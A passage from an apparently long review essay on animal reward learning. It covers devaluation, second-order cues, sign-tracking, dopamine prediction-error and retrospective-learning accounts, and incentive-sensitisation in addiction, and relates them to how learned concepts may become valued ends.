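The companion study limits what one can conclude from rats that kept working after devaluation. If the memory of a particular food can make a cue worth working for, then working for a cue doesn't show that the cue has become an end unless devaluation has first removed the appeal of that memory. The noise is a special case, though, because the experimenters designed its training to keep it from gaining general value. An ordinary food cue both evokes a particular food and has general value, and its general value seems to be enough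 to keep rats pressing after the food has become worthless.

Rigoli takes the result of Parkinson and colleagues as proof that the cue had become valuable in itself. But the general value that survived could also be a prediction that the rats had not had a chance to correct. A temporal-difference learner would not lower the cue's value until it encountered the cue again, even if it already refused the sugar.

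During the test, the rats met the cue many times without food, which should have lowered any expectation that food would follow it. Yet in Burke and colleagues' healthy control rats, the preference for the cue grew over the three days. This seems to be evidence against an outdated expectation of food, but the experimenters measured preference by comparing the two responses, so it could have grown because the rats gave up on the control cue. The food cue also lasted one second in the test instead of 30 seconds as in training, and the food cup was gone, so the rats may not have applied what they learned in the test to the original cue.

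The study of brain damage adds one more piece of evidence. Rats with damage to the basolateral amygdala learned to expect food after the cue as well as healthy rats did, and they refused the pellets that had made them ill. Yet they responded no more for the food cue than for the control cue. Knowing that a cue predicts food is therefore not enough to make a rat work for the cue. (In most of these rats the damage also reached the neighbouring central nucleus, so the experiment does not show exactly which cells matter.)

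### Cues two steps from the reward

Second-order conditioning can also give value to a cue that has never come directly before a reward. Ross Rizley and Robert Rescorla (1972) used it to study what such a cue brings to an animal's mind. They taught rats to fear a light by following it with a shock, then sounded a tone before the light without giving any more shocks. The rats came to fear the tone and stopped pressing a lever for food while it sounded. The researchers then showed the light alone until the rats no longer feared it, but the rats still feared the tone.

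If the tone had frightened the rats only by reminding them of the light, they should have stopped fearing the tone once they stopped fearing the light. Rizley and Rescorla did find that pattern with sensory preconditioning, in which they first followed the tone with the light, and only later followed the light with a shock. After this training, the rats seemed to reason from tone to light and from light to shock.

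Peter Holland and Rescorla (1975) obtained a similar result with food. After training, they devalued the food, either by spinning the rats to make them sick or by letting them eat their fill. A cue that had come directly before food now excited the rats less, while a cue that had come only before that cue excited them as much as ever. In Parkinson and colleagues' experiment, however, a cue that had come directly before food could still reinforce lever pressing after devaluation, so whether a cue seems to keep its value depends partly on which behaviour the experimenter measures.

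These results do not show that the second-order cue had become an end in itself, because a temporal-difference learner would also keep the tone's value unchanged until the tone and the light occurred together again. Second-order cues can also depend on first-order cues. Rashotte, Griffin and Sisk (1977) trained pigeons to peck at lit discs and found that the birds pecked less at a second-order disc once the first-order disc had lost its effect.

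The order of training also affects whether rats will work for a cue. They work for a second-order cue but not for a preconditioned one, even though the preconditioned cue makes them look for food. This result is perhaps the best evidence against the objection that rats work for cues only because they expect food. It is hard to reconcile with the finding that rats worked for the noise because it reminded them of banana pellets. One difference is that the noise had come directly before real pellets, whereas the rats had to infer that food would follow the preconditioned cue.

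Animals also work for cues that signal whether another cue will be followed by food. In *Occasion setters attain incentive motivational value*, Fraser and Janak (2019) trained 50 rats with a cue that led to food only if another cue came first. The rats worked to obtain the earlier cue, and attempts to change its value had little effect.

### What happens when the body's needs change

Experimenters can also keep the reward the same and change the animal's need for it. Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge did this with rats that had never lacked salt. Occasionally, a metal lever came out of the wall and a sound played. Eight seconds later, the lever withdrew and a tube squirted intensely salty water into the rat's mouth. The rats soon learned to avoid the lever, and one stayed pressed against the opposite wall.

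The experimenters then injected the rats with two drugs that produce the bodily state of severe salt deficiency. The next time the lever came out, with no salty water to follow, the rats went straight to it, jumped on it and gnawed it. The cue's value changed as soon as the rats' needs changed, whereas in the devaluation experiments cues kept a value that the food had lost.

Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine found something close to the opposite. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and to pull a chain for dry food pellets. They then tested the rats when they were thirsty but not hungry, with the lever and chain disconnected. Only the sugar water would have relieved their thirst, but the rats pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain. Other rats, which had drunk sugar water while thirsty before training, strongly preferred the lever in the same test.

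An animal learns how good a reward is in a particular state of need by consuming it in that state, which Dickinson and Balleine call *incentive learning*. The full rats that Rigoli describes had to learn about their food in this way.

Incentive learning also seems to apply to conditioned reinforcers. In one experiment, rats learned to press a lever for a cue that had come with food, and the experimenters then paired the cue with a painful shock. Rats that encountered the cue again pressed less than rats that did not. The rats thus treated the cue rather like a food that had made them ill, whose new value they had to learn by experience. This would be expected if they were working for the cue itself, though it doesn't show whether they valued it as an end.

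Timing may explain why the rats changed their minds about salt at once but had to learn about sugar water. In the salt experiment, the cue lasted eight seconds and the salt arrived as it ended. A rat that pressed a lever for sugar water still had to walk to where the drink arrived and open a flap.

Balleine noticed in 1992 that a change in hunger affected how often rats opened the flap to reach food more than how often they pressed the lever. Rats trained while hungry kept pressing the lever when they were full, but seldom opened the flap. Rats trained while full pressed slowly when they were hungry, but opened the flap often. This comparison is more informative than one between the salt and sugar experiments, because the same rat treated two steps towards the same food differently. The smell of food at the flap could have caused the difference, but in 1995 Balleine, Dickinson and colleagues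 designed a test of the question and again found that incentive learning mattered more for actions further from the food.

Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine that evening and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he saw the fruit on the stalls, and he gagged when he put a piece in his mouth.

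One explanation is that an imminent reward triggers specific bodily preparations, such as salivation or nausea, which inborn circuits can evaluate according to current need, while more distant steps depend on a general stored value that only experience can update. Dayan's model makes the same prediction, because its inborn evaluator contributes most when the reward follows closely. But timing may not be the whole explanation, because salt could be a special case. Krieckhaus and Wolf (1968) trained thirsty rats to press a lever for salty water and found that they pressed more when they later lacked salt, even though they had not tasted the salty water in that state.

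Some steps in a plan can therefore respond to the animal's present needs while others do not. The full rat that presses the lever and then ignores the flap seems to want the food at first but not a few seconds later. Whether an animal wants a reward may depend on how close the reward is.

### Rats that chew the lever

Animals also differ in how they respond to a cue that predicts a reward. In autoshaping, a lever enters a rat's cage for a few seconds, and then food pellets drop into a dish elsewhere, whatever the rat does. In *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, Heck, Quertemont and Anselme (2026) describe how some rats, called *goal-trackers*, wait at the dish while the lever is out. Others, called *sign-trackers*, go to the lever and sniff, nibble or bite it. A third group alternates between the two.

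Both kinds of rat learn equally well that the lever predicts food, but seeing it triggers a surge of dopamine mainly in sign-trackers. Sign-trackers also keep approaching the lever when the food becomes less appealing or stops coming, while goal-trackers adjust more readily. Robinson and Flagel (2009) found that the lever is an effective conditioned reinforcer for sign-trackers, which work to see it, but not for goal-trackers.

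The form of the cue also affects its motivational value. When experimenters replaced the lever with a tone, all the rats went to the dish, and the tone became an equally good conditioned reinforcer for sign-trackers and goal-trackers. When they presented the lever and tone together, the two cues gained different amounts of motivational value. A rat can approach and bite a lever but not a tone, so a cue may become more attractive than an equally reliable one partly because of what the animal can do with it. The salience term in the Rescorla-Wagner rule can allow for differences between cues, but a fixed salience for each cue would not explain why the lever affects sign-trackers and goal-trackers so differently.

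Uncertainty also makes a cue more attractive. Heck and colleagues report that rats respond more strongly to a cue that is sometimes followed by food than to one that always is, and that this extra attraction can last after the uncertainty has gone. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a cue followed by food half the time would end up with a value of about 0.5, and a fully reliable cue would have a value of 1. The rats respond more strongly to the cue with the lower value, so a cue's attraction cannot simply reflect how much food it predicts.

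Sign-trackers may not value the lever for itself. Heck and colleagues also describe computer models of learning in which sign-trackers differ by updating the values of cues more slowly, not by giving those values more weight when choosing what to do. A rat of this kind could keep returning to the lever only because its forecast of reward was slow to fall.

### Responses that come back

A prediction of reward that falls slowly should still fall eventually. *Extinction*, the decline of a learned response when the reward no longer follows, usually happens if the experimenter continues for long enough. *Reward-Related Behavioral Paradigms for Addiction Research in the Mouse* reports that mice of a common laboratory strain took about 12 sessions to learn to respond to a signal for a reward, and about 8 sessions to stop responding after the reward ended.

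The experimenters then revived the response by bringing back the cue that had accompanied the reward, with or without rewards. Out of a possible 30 responses, the mice made about 7 to 10 more than they had in the last extinction session, and the cue worked about as well alone as with rewards. This revival is called *reinstatement*. Extinguished responses can also return after a rest, without any reminder. For example, a rat that has stopped freezing at a tone that once predicted a shock may freeze again when it hears the tone after a break.

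Extinction thus seems to add new learning without fully erasing the old. This weakens a common argument that conditioned reinforcers are only forecasts of reward because they stop working once the rewards stop. But the return of a response does not show that the animal seeks the cue for itself. The animal might store one forecast for times when food is available and another for times when it is not, and a reminder could lead it to use the first.

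### Telling an old forecast from a new end

Animals can also keep responding after a reward is devalued when they have no special cue to want. In the mouse experiments, some mice learned to press a lever for pellets, reaching about 15 presses a minute. The experimenters then paired the pellets with sickness, and these mice ate fewer of them than a comparison group did. Back in the training box, the two groups' lever pressing did not differ significantly. The mice may have pressed out of habit, or they may have needed to taste the pellets again before the sickness affected their pressing. Either explanation seems more plausible than that they had come to value lever pressing for itself.

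Conditioned-reinforcement tests use a new lever, so an old habit of pressing cannot explain the result. It is harder to rule out that the rat presses because it still expects something good after the cue. Researchers can change what a language model believes and watch what it does, but they cannot tell a rat that the sugar is now worthless. They would have to follow the cue with the sickening sugar until the rat no longer expected anything good after it. If the rat still worked for the cue, the case that the cue had become an end in itself would be much stronger. If it stopped, they would not know whether it had corrected its forecast or lost an end, since a learned end may also be unlearned.

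Persistence alone cannot show that a rat seeks a light for itself. A rat that presses hundreds of times for a light that never leads to food looks like the agent in the reward-shaping example, which kept returning to the lit box for its own sake. But a rat that updates its forecasts of food slowly would also press many times before it stopped. Its behaviour provides no separate measure of how quickly it should learn, so slow enough updating could explain any amount of persistence that an acquired end could explain.

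Experimenters have partly worked around this by controlling what each cue could have taught the rat, as Burke and colleagues did with the flavoured pellets. But they still had to infer from a rat's training what it was anticipating when it pressed the lever. Two rats could press equally often even if one anticipated banana pellets and the other anticipated no food at all. Distinguishing between them requires measuring what the cue activates in the brain as the rat presses.

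## What recording and stimulating dopamine circuits shows

Recordings can show whether dopamine neurons respond to a light that used to come before food, and whether they still respond when the rat no longer wants the food. Experimenters can also pair the light with direct stimulation of these neurons instead of food. If a rat then works for the light, a memory of food can't explain why.

### The response moves from the juice to the light

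Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared recordings of dopamine neurons in monkeys with the temporal-difference learning algorithm. In one task, a small light came on and the monkey touched a lever to get a drop of fruit juice. Early in training, most dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as it saw the light, and the neurons fired in response to the light instead of the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing dropped below its normal rate at the moment the juice should have come.

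This is the pattern of a reward prediction error. The model also predicts that when several cues come in a row, the burst will move to the earliest reliable one.

The neurons responded to a morsel of apple much as they did to juice, and most of them behaved alike. Their activity seems to reflect how much better things are than expected, but not what the good thing is. Such a signal cannot identify the light as the cue to value. In the model, the error reaches many brain areas at once but changes only the weights of cues whose representations are active at that moment.

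The model predicts when the juice will come by dividing the wait after the light into small steps, each with its own weight. Schultz and colleagues acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how brains represent such a wait, and critics of the theory have since focused on the model's assumption about it.

The recordings do not show that the burst causes learning. *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning* (Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues, 2013) tested this on the added cue in a blocking experiment. The researchers used optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so that a laser can switch them on. They activated rats' dopamine neurons as the expected food arrived, to imitate a prediction error. This caused a lasting increase in how much the rats looked for food when the added cue came on.

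### Rats whose dopamine response stays with the food

The burst does not move to the cue in every animal. In *A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning*, Flagel, Clark and colleagues (2011) studied two lines of rats bred over 20 generations for high or low activity in a new place. In autoshaping, rats from the active line became sign-trackers, which went to the lever, and rats from the less active line became goal-trackers, which went to the food tray. Both lines learned at the same rate.

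The researchers measured dopamine release in the core of the nucleus accumbens over six days, in five rats from each line. In the sign-trackers, the dopamine response to the lever grew and the response to the food shrank, as in the monkeys. In the goal-trackers, the response to the food stayed high and the response to the lever did not grow reliably. Eleven ordinary rats, six sign-trackers and five goal-trackers, showed the same difference.

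Dopamine release grew in the sign-trackers, the rats that found the lever attractive. If it simply reflected how well the lever predicted food, it should have changed in the same way in both groups. Sign-trackers also worked harder than goal-trackers to make the lever appear, although the goal-trackers worked for it a little. The difference in dopamine release is the strongest recording evidence for the incentive-salience theory, in which dopamine makes a cue "wanted".

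Flagel and colleagues also gave rats a drug that blocks dopamine receptors during seven training sessions, then tested them without it. Rats from the sign-tracking line still did not approach the lever. Those from the goal-tracking line went to the tray as readily as rats that had never had the drug, so they had learned about the food while the drug suppressed their behaviour.

A later study, *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes*, complicates this result. It used drugs that block particular types of dopamine receptor, and found that learning to go to the food tray requires D1 receptors, while learning to approach a lever requires both D1 and D2. Goal-tracking therefore seems to depend on dopamine, but less than sign-tracking does. Flagel and colleagues also recorded in only one brain region, and noted that goal-trackers might have prediction errors elsewhere.

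Recordings from single neurons in the accumbens agree with the dopamine measurements. *Sign Tracking and Goal Tracking Are Characterized by Distinct Patterns* reports that the firing evoked by food fell during the first session in sign-trackers but not in goal-trackers.

Heck and colleagues describe attempts to reconcile the two theories. In one version, sign-trackers rely on *model-free* learning, which stores a value for the cue and updates it using prediction errors. Goal-trackers rely more on *model-based* learning, which stores which events follow which and calculates values when needed. Dopamine could then carry a prediction error and also make cues attractive, but mainly in animals that depend on stored values.

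Researchers are still working out what makes an animal a sign-tracker or a goal-tracker. Amissah, Tripi and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine receptor sensitivity and Pavlovian conditioned approach*, found that rats that reacted strongly to a drug acting on D2 receptors also touched the lever more. The role of acetylcholine, another chemical messenger, is less certain. Heck and colleagues associate high levels of it in the cortex with goal-tracking, but Rakowski, King and colleagues (2026), in *Activation of basal forebrain cholinergic neurons promotes the attribution of incentive salience*, found that activating a group of acetylcholine neurons during training increased sign-tracking.

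It is also uncertain how far a sign-tracker's attraction to the lever outlasts its desire for the food. *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* found that sign-tracking persisted after the food was devalued, whereas goal-tracking declined, but *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model* notes that other researchers have contested such findings.

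### Giving a cue value without any food

Saunders, Richard and colleagues (2018), in *Dopamine neurons create Pavlovian conditioned stimuli with circuit-defined motivational properties*, asked whether dopamine activity is enough to make a cue attractive. They turned on a light and a tone for seven seconds and, during the last five, activated the rats' dopamine neurons with a laser. The rats had 25 such pairings in each session and never received food. Control rats either received the same cues and laser pulses at separate times or had neurons that did not respond to the laser.

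When the laser activated neurons in the ventral tegmental area, the group of eight rats came to approach the light much more than the controls did. They later pressed a lever to turn on the light and tone, even though the laser was off. Dopamine activity alone had turned a neutral cue into a conditioned reinforcer.

When the laser instead stimulated dopamine neurons in the substantia nigra, a neighbouring part of the midbrain, the cue made rats run and turn in circles, but they did not approach it or press a lever for it. They still poked their noses into a hole to receive the laser about as often as the other group did. Dopamine activity can therefore reinforce an action without making the accompanying cue attractive. Further tests traced the attraction to neurons that project to the core of the accumbens. Stimulating neurons that project to its outer part, the shell, reinforced nose-poking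 but did not make a cue attractive.

These rats had no flavour or smell of food to remember, so the cue could become a conditioned reinforcer without evoking a particular food. They could still have been pressing because they expected more stimulation. In a related experiment, the dopamine neurons came to respond to the cue, and their activity dipped when the laser did not follow it. After one session of 25 cues without the laser, the neural response and the rats' movements had both fallen to about their levels on the first day of training. The cue's ability to excite the rats therefore seemed to depend on a prediction that experience could correct, though this session did not test whether they would still press a lever for the cue.

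In *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations*, Pan-Vazquez, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025) separated the cue from the stimulation more directly. They trained mice to turn a small wheel left or right. One direction produced a tone on 70% of trials and the other on 10%, and the better direction changed without warning, usually after 20 to 40 trials. If the mouse licked a dry spout within a second of the tone, it received one second of stimulation in the ventral tegmental area.

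The mice adjusted their choices when the better direction changed, but they did not always lick the spout after hearing the tone. They tended to collect the stimulation less often in the sessions where they chose best, and skipping it made no difference to their next choice. When the researchers fitted a learning model to the choices, they set the value of a tone with stimulation to 1 and estimated the value of a tone without it from the data. The estimate was also very close to 1.

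In another group, the researchers removed the need to lick, so the tone and stimulation began together immediately after a successful choice. These mice performed much worse in sessions without the tone, even though they received the same stimulation. Pan-Vazquez and colleagues conclude that the mice were working for the tone, and that the stimulation mattered because it had made the tone valuable.

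Dopamine may first make a stimulus valuable, and the animal may then use that stimulus to learn which actions to take. Recordings from 5,109 units in the striatum, the larger structure that includes the accumbens, support this two-step process. The stimulated dopamine neurons send most of their fibres to the accumbens, where about 56% of the neurons responded to the tone but only 14% tracked how good each choice was. In the middle part of the caudoputamen, a neighbouring region that receives fewer of these fibres, 27% tracked how good each choice was.

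This is better evidence than lever pressing that an animal can seek a cue without seeking what follows it at that moment. But the tone signaled available stimulation throughout training, so the experiment couldn't show whether the mice would still seek the tone after the stimulation had stopped for good. Mice can also have other reasons to care whether a cue accompanies a reward. For example, a clear sound may make it easier to tell which choice succeeded.

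In *Sensory Cues Potentiate VTA Dopamine Mediated Reinforcement*, Wolff and Saunders (2024) found that rats readily worked to stimulate their own dopamine neurons without a cue, although they did it much more when a cue accompanied the stimulation. The mice may therefore have depended on the tone because their task was more demanding, requiring them to keep track of which direction was currently better.

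Mice that earn the tone and then ignore the spout resemble the sated rats in Balleine's experiments, which pressed the lever for food but seldom opened the flap to get it. Dopamine may contribute more to seeking a reward than to collecting it. *Mesolimbic dopamine projections mediate cue-motivated reward seeking but not reward retrieval* reports that suppressing dopamine neurons or their connections in rats reduced cue-motivated seeking but not collecting.

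### Attraction to something painful

Stimulation can also make an animal approach something that hurts it. In *Wanting what hurts*, Nguyen and Berridge (2025) put rats in a box with a metal rod that gave an electric shock when touched. A laser activated neurons in the central nucleus of the amygdala whenever a rat came within two centimetres of the rod. In 19 of the rats, the laser activated only neurons with D1 dopamine receptors.

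Control rats touched the rod about three times on the first day and less than once on the third. They kicked bedding towards it, which rats do to defend themselves against a threat, and then kept away. Rats whose D1 neurons were stimulated received about 14 or 15 shocks on each of the three days and rarely tried to bury the rod. When the researchers put a barrier the size of a shoebox in the way, these rats climbed over it and received about ten shocks in 20 minutes, compared with just over one for the controls.

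The rats might have been approaching the rod only to turn on a pleasant laser. To check, the researchers let them turn it on by touching an empty spout or poking their noses into a hole, and about 60% did. The D1 rats that never worked for the laser had still received about 14 shocks a day from the rod, compared with 17 for those that did. This suggests that the stimulation made the rod itself attractive. But only four D1 rats never worked for the laser, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. A rat might also want the laser near the rod but not in another box.

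On the fourth day the laser stayed off, and shocks in the D1 group fell to about two. They rose again to between 11 and 12 when the laser came back on the fifth day. The rats' attraction to the rod depended almost entirely on their brain state when they were near it, much as a rat's attraction to salt depends on whether it lacks salt.

Earlier work by the same laboratory illustrates how much the choice of target can depend on when stimulation occurs. Rats could choose between sugar and cocaine, only one of which was paired with stimulation of the central amygdala. Those that received the stimulation with sugar pursued sugar and ignored cocaine, and those that received it with cocaine did the opposite. The stimulation was the same in both groups, and it made whatever the rat was pursuing at the time more attractive.

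### When the rat is already full

Suppose a rat learns that a tone comes before food, and then eats until it is full. If its brain only stores a value for the tone, that value should stay high until the rat hears the tone and gets the food again while full. If its brain recalculates the value, the value should drop the first time the full rat hears the tone.

Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* by measuring dopamine in the accumbens core of 20 rats. The rats first learned that a five-second tone preceded a food pellet. Then, on different days, they spent half an hour with unlimited pellets, with their ordinary food, or with no food. Afterwards, most of the rats heard the tone three times without receiving a pellet.

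Rats that had eaten pellets showed a smaller dopamine response the first time the tone sounded than rats that had eaten nothing. Eating ordinary food reduced the response by the second time. A learner that only stores values from past pairings could not adjust this quickly. But the dopamine response to an actual pellet was as large in full rats as in hungry ones.

The response to the tone also returned to normal within two pairings once pellets followed the tone again, even though the rats had just eaten their fill. Robke and colleagues suggest that the undiminished response to the pellets retrained the response to the tone. If so, one part of the system had recomputed the tone's value, while another part still responded to the food as it had when the rats were hungry and restored the old value.

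A fully recomputed value should also depend on which food the rat has eaten. A rat full of pellets has lost both its hunger and its appetite for pellets, so its response to the tone should fall further than that of a rat full of ordinary food. Instead, the response fell by about the same amount in both cases. Fullness may lower the pull of all food cues together, as a single hunger factor in Zhang and colleagues' κ model would. This would explain the immediate drop without any memory of a particular food, but not why the response recovered while the rats were still full.

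These findings may also help explain why rats in earlier experiments kept working for a cue after its food had made them ill. Illness puts a rat off one food but still lets it get hungry, whereas a large meal reduces hunger itself. If a cue's general value depends on hunger, the cue would motivate the rat less after a large meal but not after illness. Nobody measured dopamine in those experiments, so this explanation remains a guess.

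The dopamine response to food does sometimes change when the food becomes less appealing. In an earlier study by Robke's laboratory, full rats released less dopamine when they received unexpected pellets at the start of a session. *Dopamine activity encodes the changing valence of the same stimulus* (Loh, Hurh and colleagues, 2025) found that dopamine activity in response to a taste changed when the taste became associated with illness. Whether the brain updates the value of a reward seems to depend on how and when the reward lost its appeal.

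### Learning that one neutral thing follows another

If dopamine signaled only information about reward, it should play no part in learning that one neutral sound follows another. Sensory preconditioning, which Rizley and Rescorla used with shocks, can test this with food. An animal first learns that cue C precedes cue X, and only later that X precedes food, so C cannot acquire a stored value of its own.

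Sharpe, Chang and colleagues (2017), in *Dopamine transients are sufficient and necessary for acquisition of model-based associations*, combined sensory preconditioning with blocking. They taught rats that cue A preceded cue X, and then presented A and C together before X. Since A already predicted X, the rats should have learned little about C. But when the researchers briefly activated dopamine neurons as X began, the rats learned that C led to X, and after X had been paired with food, they looked for food when they heard C. Suppressing dopamine activity impaired this kind of learning in ordinary sensory preconditioning.

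Dopamine can therefore help an animal learn which events follow which, as well as how good they are. Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning* by presenting the cue after the reward instead of before it. Rats still learned associations between the two, and suppressing dopamine neurons at the transition from reward to cue abolished that learning. The cue had not become unpleasant or easy to ignore, so a change in its value could not explain the result.

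Dopamine also responds to things that are merely new. Kutlu, Zachry and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine signaling in the nucleus accumbens core mediates latent inhibition*, found that unfamiliar neutral cues caused dopamine release in mice, and that the response faded with repetition. This fading may help explain why animals learn slowly about a cue they have often met without consequence. Because novelty alone can cause dopamine release, a dopamine response to a cue does not by itself show that the animal values the cue.

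Sharpe's results are compatible with a prediction error if the error can be about something other than reward. Suppressing the dopamine burst at a food cue would show whether the burst works as an error or as a prediction. If the burst is the prediction of food, suppressing it should stop the cue from blocking learning about other cues. If the burst is an error that teaches the animal about whatever came earlier, the cue should still block that learning, but the animal should fail to learn about a new cue that comes before the food cue.

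Rats look for food after a preconditioned cue but will not work to obtain that cue. Saunders and colleagues' rats, however, worked for a cue that had accompanied dopamine stimulation. So dopamine can help an animal learn that C leads to X without making C a conditioned reinforcer. The effect of a burst of dopamine probably depends on which neurons receive it, what is happening at the time and how often it accompanies the cue.

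### Looking back from the reward

A more radical alternative holds that animals learn by looking back from an important event to what usually comes before it, rather than by comparing rewards with predictions. *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor, Namboodiri and colleagues, 2022) develops this idea into a model of retrospective causal learning.

Suppose a mouse gets sugar after each of 10 bells, and another 30 times without a bell. Sugar follows the bell 100% of the time, but the bell precedes sugar only 25% of the time. The model starts with the 25%, compares it with how often a bell would precede sugar by chance, and converts the result into a prediction of how often sugar will follow the bell. In this account, dopamine signals that an event is important enough for the animal to learn its cause. The event can be a reward or a cue that has come to be associated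 with one.

Most of the classic results, including blocking, fit both theories. Jeong and colleagues therefore designed 11 tests for which the theories make different predictions, and measured dopamine release in the accumbens core of mice. The difference is especially clear in four of these tests.

| Test | Prediction-error account | Retrospective account | Dopamine response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice new to sugar receive drops at random times | Response to sugar falls slightly | Response to sugar rises | Rose in every mouse |
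| The delay between tone and sugar grows from 3 to 9 seconds | Response to tone falls | Little or no change | No significant change |
| Sugar stops following the tone | Response to tone disappears as licking stops | Response to tone outlasts licking | Outlasted licking |
| A second tone sounds before the first tone's sugar arrives | Response to second tone is negative | Smaller but positive response | Smaller but positive |

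The random drops of sugar are perhaps the strongest evidence. A reward is most surprising when an animal first receives it, so a pure prediction error should be largest at the start. The mice licked up the sugar eagerly from the first drop, so they probably weren't discovering only gradually that they liked it.

Supporters of prediction error reply that Jeong and colleagues tested one version of temporal-difference learning, with one way of dividing up time. *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025) reports an experiment that supports a different version. Mice learned that a cue preceded a reward, and then received extra rewards between trials. When the extra rewards came without a cue, the mice licked less after the original cue and their dopamine response to it fell. When a different cue preceded the extra rewards, neither the licking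 nor the dopamine response changed.

In both cases, many rewards arrived without the original cue before them, so the retrospective model predicts that the backward association should have weakened in both. The results conflict with that prediction. A temporal-difference model can explain them if it assigns a suitable value to the time between trials. Rewards that arrive without any cue raise the value of that time, so the cue's arrival increases value by less.

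The dispute continued in 2026 with *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, which reports that the amount mice learned from each pairing of cue and reward was proportional to the time between rewards. A mouse with six widely spaced rewards in an hour should thus learn about as much in total as one with 60. The retrospective model predicts this proportional rule. A standard prediction-error model with a fixed learning rate would instead learn more from more pairings. With a rate of 0.01, for instance, a cue's value would reach 0.45 after 60 pairings but only 0.06 after six. To match the mice, the model would need a learning rate that changes with the time between rewards.

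Timing also affects the shape of the dopamine signal. Dopamine sometimes rises gradually as an animal approaches a reward, which a theory that predicts brief bursts does not easily explain. Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, found that these gradual rises occurred only when the gaps between trials were short relative to the trials.

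None of the three theories explains all the findings. The retrospective model still has to explain the results with announced rewards, simple prediction-error models do not easily explain those with random drops of sugar, and incentive salience describes dopamine's effect on a cue's attraction better than it explains how the cue is chosen. The theories are also partly compatible. As McClure and colleagues proposed, a prediction error could determine which cue gains value, while dopamine release at the cue makes the animal approach it.

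### Where the dispute matters for learned concepts

The goal-trackers suggest that predicting a reward is not enough to make something attractive. They knew that the lever meant food, but they weren't much attracted to it. A person could likewise know, for example, that respecting tradition wins approval, but pursue it only when approval is useful. If incentive salience is a separate process from reward prediction, some people might come to find tradition attractive in its own right while others with the same experience would not.

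Prediction-error and retrospective models of learning imply different outcomes when the approval stops. In the simplest prediction-error model, the value of tradition falls each time approval fails to follow. In the retrospective model, learning works backward from approval to tradition, so the association doesn't change when approval no longer occurs. Under that model, tradition could keep its importance to the dopamine system even after the person stops expecting approval.

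A persistent dopamine response to a concept would be another reason why persistence alone does not show that the concept has become an end. But the response would not necessarily keep the person acting on the concept. In the experiment by Jeong and colleagues, mice stopped licking in anticipation of the sugar while their dopamine neurons still responded to the tone. The dopamine response does not always persist, either. In the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, it disappeared together with the behaviour.

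The theories also suggest different ways to weaken an unwanted value. On the retrospective account, the association between tradition and approval may survive if approval stops, but it should weaken if the person gets plenty of approval for other things, because tradition will then precede a smaller share of it. In Jeong and colleagues' experiments, adding unannounced sugar did reduce the dopamine response to the tone faster than stopping the sugar altogether. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026) extends the retrospective account to the erasure of memories.

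Some rewards differ in kind as well as amount, and an animal may learn about each kind separately. Garr, Cheng, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies*, found that dopamine responses reflect the relation between a particular cue and a particular reward. If someone has come to value tradition because it brings approval, receiving approval for other things might therefore weaken that value more than receiving an equally welcome gift of money would.

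If the spacing rule applies to people, a concept that brings approval twice a year could gain as much value from those two occasions as another concept gains from approval every week. How often a concept had preceded a reward would then be a poor predictor of how much a person valued it.

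## What addiction shows about value that outlasts pleasure

In the laser experiments, activating dopamine neurons gave value to a light without any food. Addictive drugs have a similar effect because they raise dopamine levels, cocaine directly and nicotine and heroin indirectly. Some people keep seeking these drugs for years, even when they enjoy them less than before or sincerely want to stop. Addiction is therefore a good place to look for value that grows without an increase in pleasure.

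Redish (2021) points out in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* that addiction is still hard to define. Robinson and Berridge (1993), in *The neural basis of drug craving*, use the word for compulsive drug seeking and taking at the expense of most other activities. At the time, most researchers thought that people start taking a drug because it feels good and later keep taking it to avoid the illness of withdrawal. Robinson and Berridge objected that people often relapse long after withdrawal has ended, and that they often want a drug more while enjoying it less.

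### Incentive-sensitisation theory

With repeated use, some effects of a drug weaken (tolerance) while others strengthen (*sensitisation*). According to Robinson and Berridge's incentive-sensitisation theory, repeated drug use sensitises the dopamine system in vulnerable people, perhaps permanently. This system produces "wanting", so the same drug comes to produce more of it. Learning directs the extra "wanting" to taking the drug and to things that accompany it, such as a syringe or a particular street. "Liking" depends on other circuits that do not sensitise, so it can stay the same or fall.

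Thirty years later, Robinson and Berridge still defend the theory in nearly this form. They accept some blame for the misunderstanding that pleasure must decline as addiction develops, because a diagram in the 1993 paper showed it declining. The theory requires only that "wanting" grows more than "liking". They also stress that a sensitised dopamine system overreacts to drug cues and vivid thoughts of the drug, which cause bursts of desire, but is not constantly overactive.

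The theory applies to a minority of drug users. Robinson and Berridge cite estimates that 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and that fewer than 4% of people who receive opioids for pain develop problematic use. Many people who abuse drugs in their teens or twenties stop on their own by their thirties or forties. These people may never have become sensitised.

### Three marks of an incentive stimulus

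*Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* (Robinson and Berridge, 2026) lists three properties of a cue that has acquired incentive salience: animals work to obtain it, it attracts their attention and draws them towards it, and it energises their search for the drug.

Drug cues can acquire the first property, but this may take a lot of training. In *Cues Paired with either Rapid or Slower Self-Administered Cocaine Injections* (Samaha, Minogianis and Nachar, 2011), rats poked their noses into a hole to get cocaine, which came with a visual cue. The rats then got a lever that produced only the cue. They pressed it more than an inactive lever after 24 sessions of training, but not after three.

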